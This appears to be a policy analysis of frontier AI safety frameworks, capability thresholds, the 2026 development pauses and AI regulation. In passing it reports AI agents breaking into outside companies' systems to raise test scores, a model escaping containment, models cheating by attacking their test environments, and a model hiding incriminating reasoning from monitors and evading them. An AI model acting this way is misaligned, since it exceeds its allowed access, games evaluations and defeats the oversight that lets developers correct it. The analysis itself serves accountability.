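| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour | A strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

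The last recommendation is very demanding. Anthropic says the controls would have to restrict even a company's chief executive. The argument would also have to allow for the possibility that AI systems had manipulated the evidence, since by then they might be doing much of the research behind it.

The biggest change in version 3.0 was the removal of the promise to stop. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic explained that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

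Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. It does not commit to delay if a careless competitor has equally capable models, which is the situation it says it wants to prepare for. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

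The old commitment was already weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

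Some of the other losses got less attention. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher required a written case that its misalignment risks were acceptable. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the commitment. The new version also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explaining why.

In return, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals that it doesn't treat as binding. In the reports, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

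### Flexibility and lost commitment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive. They argue that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which might put it far behind; keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk; or drop the promise and openly explain why, which they think is best. They also value the Risk Reports, partly because these cover some models that only Anthropic's employees use.

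Williams and Freund's case depends on the claim that Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway. If so, the public lost a promise it could not have relied on. But a promise to pause can influence a company even when a pause is unlikely, because executives know that breaking the promise would embarrass them. Williams and Freund accept that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

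The new standard is also vague. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its weights, but honest experts may disagree about whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge the arguments. The requirement for a strong argument also makes planning hard. Engineers with a year to build a safeguard need to know fairly early whether it has to stop criminals or states, although the recommendations specify this for some thresholds.

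Still, if reaching a level brings expensive duties, the developer has a reason not to admit that its model has reached it. This is a serious problem for detailed tiers, and more precise wording wouldn't solve it. Suppose declaring a level would cost a company $300 million in safeguards and delays. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that outsiders find out, which would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of silence is $100 million, so the company saves $200 million on average by not declaring.

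This can happen without anyone lying, because staff can ask for one more test or interpret an unclear result generously. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for the rewrite.

On these figures, the company would do better to declare if the chance of discovery were above 30%, or if the duties cost less than $100 million. Anthropic's change mainly lowers the cost of the duties. That should make its reports more candid, but the duties cost less partly because Anthropic has promised fewer safeguards. If a company reports that a model is too dangerous and releases it anyway, the public is better informed but no safer unless someone acts on the report.

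A rule-maker could keep a short list of controls that every developer at a level must have, and require an argument for anything beyond it. Williams and Freund suggest some commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. Neither would burden the company enough to give it much reason to hide a model's level, and outsiders could check both without judging an argument.

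## What happened when models reached a level

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times that a model had reached a level, usually before they were sure it had. They did so even though a company can often save money by not admitting it.

### Biology and chemistry in 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help novices make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not concluded that the model could. It had been able to rule out this risk for every earlier model.

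Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged about 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged about 63%. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, so the trial justified caution but couldn't show that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day, raised the average to about 42%, and Anthropic kept it under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

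Anthropic had about three months to prepare. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and it had already published research on the new filters. The filters were running when Claude Opus 4 launched. Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would slow down a thief and give security staff more time to notice the theft.

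On 14 May, eight days before the ASL-3 protections took effect, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand employees with access to the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether the company made the change only for its stated reasons or also because it would otherwise have missed its own standard.

Anthropic described the decision as precautionary and provisional, but the protections have lasted. In July 2026, the company still promised in its policy to maintain or improve them.

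OpenAI made a similar decision in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that its models were approaching the High level in biology in June, when the company described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, help from outside experts and tighter security. About a month later, on 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored conversations for dangerous biology.

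By December, OpenAI was planning for hacking in the same way. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says the company would prepare as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on one kind of hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for cyberattack.

Six months after that, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its next major model was Critical. A company that needed a year to build the safeguards for Critical would have had to start before it reached High.

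### Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the break-ins as an autonomous effort to score higher on the test. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI specified stricter controls in the same announcement and paused only the internal work that did not meet them. The controls included isolated testing environments, limits on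 network access, better encryption of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent.

OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its models because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Much of the paused work took weeks to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to the more secure environments, and that safety research would move first. The company had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

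On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had got a perfect score on a public test of hacking ability, but the company worried that the model might have seen some answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In exercises led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in well-protected software and showed it could exploit them.

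OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This left about one request in twelve for the filters and monitoring to catch. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but capable models often recognise tests, so Astra might behave differently in real use.

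OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking features at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate efforts to find and fix weaknesses. The new safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking.

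Greater ability had also weakened one safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall, but this is reassuring only if the monitors and tests catch most of the violations.

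EconoTimes reported UK AI Security Institute results that also suggest a large jump in ability. On the institute's hardest simulated company network, Sol failed every attempt to break in, while Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt. A simulated network only approximates a real company's.

### Automated research at Anthropic

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the rate of AI progress to double, if the doubling plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Anthropic counts the test as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

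Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, though some affected the substance. The July revision covered the case where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI doubled it again. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would be no faster than before, even though AI accounted for half of it.

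In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

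METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's main assessment came out on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

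| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

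METR offered two explanations for the low last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case 1.4 would be an underestimate.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would be roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 on the 1.9 figure.

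These estimates come mostly from tasks with clear answers, but research often involves deciding which question to ask. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers.

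Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The definition allowed this, so Anthropic could declare the threshold crossed without settling whether its July models had already crossed it, which would have made the declaration almost four months late.

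When a model reached the threshold, Anthropic was firmly committed to having an outside expert review its risk reports if they contained major redactions. It also planned ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme. These plans come mainly from the company's non-binding Roadmap.

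Crossing the threshold did not by itself require a pause. Anthropic had promised to delay only if it was clearly ahead of its competitors or if they all had strong safety measures. The first condition was very unlikely to hold, because Dario Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Security that could stop attacks by leading states was also only recommended.

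### What caused the slowdowns of 2026

Companies slowed or paused work on their most capable models several times in 2026, but only sometimes said they did so because a model had reached a capability level.

| What slowed down | When | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Some use of OpenAI's leading models in its research systems | Immediately after the July incident | The Hugging Face incident |
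| OpenAI's internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | From 7 August | Astra might be Critical |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks, completed by 18 August | Both the incident and Astra's possible level |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
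| The start of training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI's slowdown began before anyone had assessed Astra's level, so the possibility that Astra was Critical can't have caused it. Axios reports that chief executive Sam Altman had said by 30 July that the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause training. It also reports that an OpenAI employee told a security conference in the week of the August announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

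Astra's level did add some requirements. In response to the events of that summer, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The clearest sign that Astra's level mattered came after 7 August, when OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work with the model.

The agents in the July incident were not Critical, because Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. For the test in which the incident happened, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it used for released models. It later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. A scheme that focuses on the highest level can miss harm from less capable models, especially if safeguards start only at release.

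OpenAI's next pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI had released Astra and described its stronger protections for internal development 17 days earlier. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. The visible containment failure was enough to justify the pause, without a model reaching a new level.

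OpenAI faced other pressures that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, after public warnings by former researchers, resignations, and reports of AI agents breaking out of their test environments. Demand for Astra had also left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that shortage gives up less by pausing research, because it can use the computers this frees to serve customers.

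Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model. This was 20 days after Anthropic said it had met its automated research threshold. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it then had.

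The decision was a change of direction. After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in October, Mowshowitz (2026) took the company's stock market filing to mean that it would not slow development on its own.

The threshold may have influenced Anthropic even though it did not require a delay. The company wanted more time to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights, and both are also prominent in its plans for models that automate research. Amodei announced another measure that fits the threshold more closely. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. He described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems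 that improve themselves.

Executives could also have delayed because of public concern, OpenAI's example, or their own belief that it was right. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But the delay applies to the pretraining of one model, so the company will probably lose less than six weeks of progress if its other research continues.

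### Whether levels change behaviour

Nobody can observe what Anthropic and OpenAI would have done without their frameworks, so the nearest substitute is to compare models from the same company at about the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, under the same management and public pressure, but gave only Opus the ASL-3 protections. OpenAI likewise treated Astra more strictly than Sol in August 2026.

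These comparisons suggest, but don't prove, that levels matter. Opus and Astra were more capable than the models they were compared with, so a careful company without levels might also have protected them better. But such a company might not have run the tests that revealed the difference.

The 2025 decisions are better evidence than Astra's delay that levels affect what companies do, because no similar incident preceded them. Such an incident could cause the same response even if levels had no effect. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that levels have an effect, and that a company influenced by its levels would add strong safeguards 90% of the time. If companies not influenced by their levels would do so 30% of the time without an incident, the 2025 decisions raise the chance to 75%. If an incident like the one at Hugging Face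 would lead 60% of those companies to act, Astra's delay raises it only to 60%.

Levels probably affected disclosure more than safeguards. OpenAI told the public about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, though it could have tightened security and said nothing until the release. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to test for hacking ability and a term for what it might have found. Competitors, customers and officials learned almost four weeks before the release that a much stronger hacking model was coming.

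Companies also changed the rules as their models approached the thresholds. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before ASL-3 took effect. In July, it revised the automated research threshold, a week before the date by which METR thought its models might already have crossed it. The July revision would not have helped Anthropic much if METR's main estimate is right, because that estimate concerns actual progress, which had roughly doubled. Anthropic made a much larger difference by removing its promise to pause, nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold. Under the older policy, it would have had to stop if it lacked the required safeguards.

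The public record is also incomplete. If a company decides that a model is just below a threshold, outsiders usually don't learn how close the decision was. METR could question Anthropic's August judgement only because the company had given it a private report.

In every case where a level required safeguards before release, the company provided them quickly enough to keep selling its newest models. Anthropic had its filters ready on the day of release, OpenAI took about a month in 2025, and Astra was on sale 27 days after the first announcement. These cases are reasonable evidence that companies will accept some expense and a short delay, but they are little evidence of what companies would do if the safeguards took a year to build and a competitor was three months behind.

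## Who sets the levels and who checks them

So far, the company that built a model has nearly always set the threshold, run most of the tests and decided how to respond. Laws in Europe and the United States now require large developers to have a framework of this kind, but mostly let the companies set the levels.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has one scheme for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. The first bans a few uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants. Chatbot makers must tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other uses, such as filtering spam, carry no special duties.

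General-purpose models have too many uses to grade one by one, so the EU AI Act sets a single threshold for them at 10²⁵ training operations. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add a smaller model that it considers just as dangerous. These exceptions partly make up for compute being a weak measure of capability.

The EU's Code of Practice adds several levels above that line. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains, developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. Signatories define their own tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must describe abilities that current models don't have,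 and each signatory must estimate when it might build a model that exceeds its highest tier.

The code can change which risks a company grades. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers, but its Preparedness Framework covers three domains and has no scale for manipulation, so OpenAI has two sets of levels for the same models.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework has to describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do when a model passes a threshold, but the company chooses the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments, uses the same compute and revenue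 cutoffs and has similar requirements.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who writes the capability levels | The developer, to the code's specifications | The developer | The developer |
| Shortest deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days | 24 hours | 72 hours |
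| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the paperwork, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a very dangerous model without needing a framework in either state.

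The American fines are also too small to make a company admit that its model has reached a level. In an earlier example, declaring a level cost a company $300 million, and keeping quiet carried a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. A $1 million fine would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of keeping quiet. The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, which would add $60 million. With that fine, declaring would cost the company less than keeping quiet if the chance of discovery were above about 19%, compared with 30% without a fine.

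Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can also encourage them to write vague ones, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

A company's safety framework can also include every required section without making the company safe. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, with blanks for a company to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the document would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

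### How California's law is working

Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes quickly. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for proof. The law is meant to produce the evidence needed to write later rules.

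More than a year after California passed its law, basic choices are still open. According to Singer and colleagues, these include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think the state needs better evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. So far, California seems to have limited ability to verify what companies say and may have to trust them. Its early choices will also affect other states, since New York and Illinois have followed its approach.

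Few people have the expertise to do the checking, and companies and governments compete to hire them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

### Officially written levels

China has gone further towards an official scale. Companies must register generative AI models that are offered to the public and can influence public opinion, and the models must pass a security assessment before release. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national standards committee TC260, includes an appendix on grading AI risks. An earlier version graded them by where a system is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is.

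That framework is guidance, however. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that China's regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems. The paper recommends that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks and make leading developers maintain frontier safety frameworks.

In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. The White House had still not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It may be sensible to keep test questions about weapons secret, but if the standard itself is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is too lenient or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

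### Proposals for a shared scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy paper, proposes that the US government write the levels. Within six months, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would come with required safeguards, as in nuclear and biosafety grading. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and buildings.

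Six months is very little time for seven or more agencies to agree on one set of definitions, given that Anthropic and OpenAI have been rewriting their own since 2023. The agencies would probably meet the deadline with rough levels, which could still be useful if they revised them often. The paper is also unclear about enforcement. It describes civil liability and penalties for companies that conceal serious risks, but mainly for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. It doesn't specify what examiners could do if a commercial model's safeguards were too weak.

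On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity as one of its measures. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is

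e^(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training with little compute, so a threshold based on it could take effect before a model is finished.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is about 5.3. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but it is harder to correct for a model having already seen the passage in training.

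Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them on its private code. Like other measures of general ability, perplexity is a poor guide to particular dangers.

OpenAI has not set the first threshold, but it says the test for passing it should focus on whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, since Astra had more control over its written reasoning than the model before it. The proposal does not specify who would judge the evidence or what would happen to a company that failed the test.

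OpenAI has elsewhere asked for government involvement. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reports across countries.

A requirement to demonstrate safety also depends on someone knowing what a good demonstration looks like. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let companies continue, and might approve dangerous models. This objection is strongest for loss of control. Reviewers have somewhat better evidence about misuse filters, because they can count how often attackers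 get past them.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) gives governments the largest role of the three. They would set safety standards and require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Laws passed in advance would also let them respond in steps, from asking for more information, tests or safeguards to restricting a company's access to computing power. Limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves would tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increased.

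| | Who decides | Scale | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, with examiners inside companies | Hazard levels in three domains, due within six months | Liability and penalties for concealing risks, mainly in defence work |
| OpenAI | Unspecified | Successive thresholds, with perplexity as one measure | Unspecified |
| Microsoft | Governments | Graduated limits, without numbers | More tests and conditions, up to limits on computing power |

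Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents internally. Microsoft partly covers this gap with its limits on automated research and its call for controls outside the model that can shut an agent down. Embedded examiners would cover more of it, because they would review safeguards while a company was still building the model.

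Congress is considering versions of several of these ideas. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before employees or customers use them. It would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models improve.

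Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

### How an outsider can review a scheme

A journalist, investor or official who can see only a company's published documents can still learn a good deal from five questions:

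1. Did the company define the line before a model reached it? OpenAI, for example, has not defined a level above the one Astra has already reached for cyberattack.
2. Do the tests match the line? A company that relies on a multiple-choice score for a line about laboratory work should show how the two are related.
3. Does the company name the safeguards, or at least the attackers they must stop? "Stop criminal gangs from stealing the weights" gives a reviewer something to check, but "take appropriate measures" does not.
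4. Who can overrule the decision? It matters whether a safety officer can stop a release that the chief executive wants, and whether the chief executive can go ahead over an objection.
5. How does the company record changes? A reviewer should be able to find the old wording, the date of the change and the reason for it.

Anthropic does fairly well on the last question. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its reward programme. The archive preserves the original wording and reports that the company met the goal on 6 October. Readers can see that the company didn't quietly lower the goal, but they have to trust its judgement that it succeeded.

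Recording a change to a safety standard doesn't justify the change. Anthropic openly announced that it was narrowing its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the standard took effect, but the timing was still a good reason to question the decision.

Some problems are visible only from inside a company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for third parties to rigorously assess companies' safety and security practices. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

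OpenAI has begun a trial of embedded assessments with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for access, interviews with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Outsiders should therefore ask who chose each assessor's questions, who pays the assessor, and whether the company can remove conclusions as well as confidential information.

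### Scoring the companies' frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion and gave the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

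Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | What it covers | Median | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
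| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who audits and what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve most easily on governance, because other industries already have established ways to run audits and give risk officers authority. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The best combined score was lowest for risk analysis, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

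Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unforeseen dangers. And most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, so an outsider could not predict what they would do.

These percentages rate companies' written commitments, not the safety of their models. A company could therefore raise its score with a promise it never kept, and a careful company that published little would score badly. The researchers also scored the presence of commitments more than their quality, and they acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement.

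The scores also depend on the criteria, which the researchers took from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the scoring study. A reviewer who thought methods from nuclear power were a poor fit for AI would choose different criteria and might rank the companies differently. The quotations and reasoning are therefore more useful than the totals, because readers can disagree with one judgement without discarding the rest.

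Some of the scores are also out of date. That month, METR listed Anthropic's policy as version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's as version 3.0. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.4 and Google DeepMind to version 3.1, and OpenAI has begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Calculating new scores would require repeating the study, but its criteria suggest which way they would move. Anthropic would probably lose points for dropping its promise to pause, since the criteria call for companies to stop if they can't provide adequate safeguards. It might gain some for publishing regular risk reports and committing to outside review of heavily redacted ones. Google DeepMind's new tracked levels could raise its score for thresholds, though they don't change who makes the decisions.

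### Common levels or each company's own

OpenAI and Anthropic measure uplift against technology from different years, and each company has its own highest threshold for automated research. A government that wants to know which of two models needs better protection must first translate between the companies' scales. If both companies used the same level definitions and tests, officials could compare the results directly, and other countries could accept them without retesting the models.

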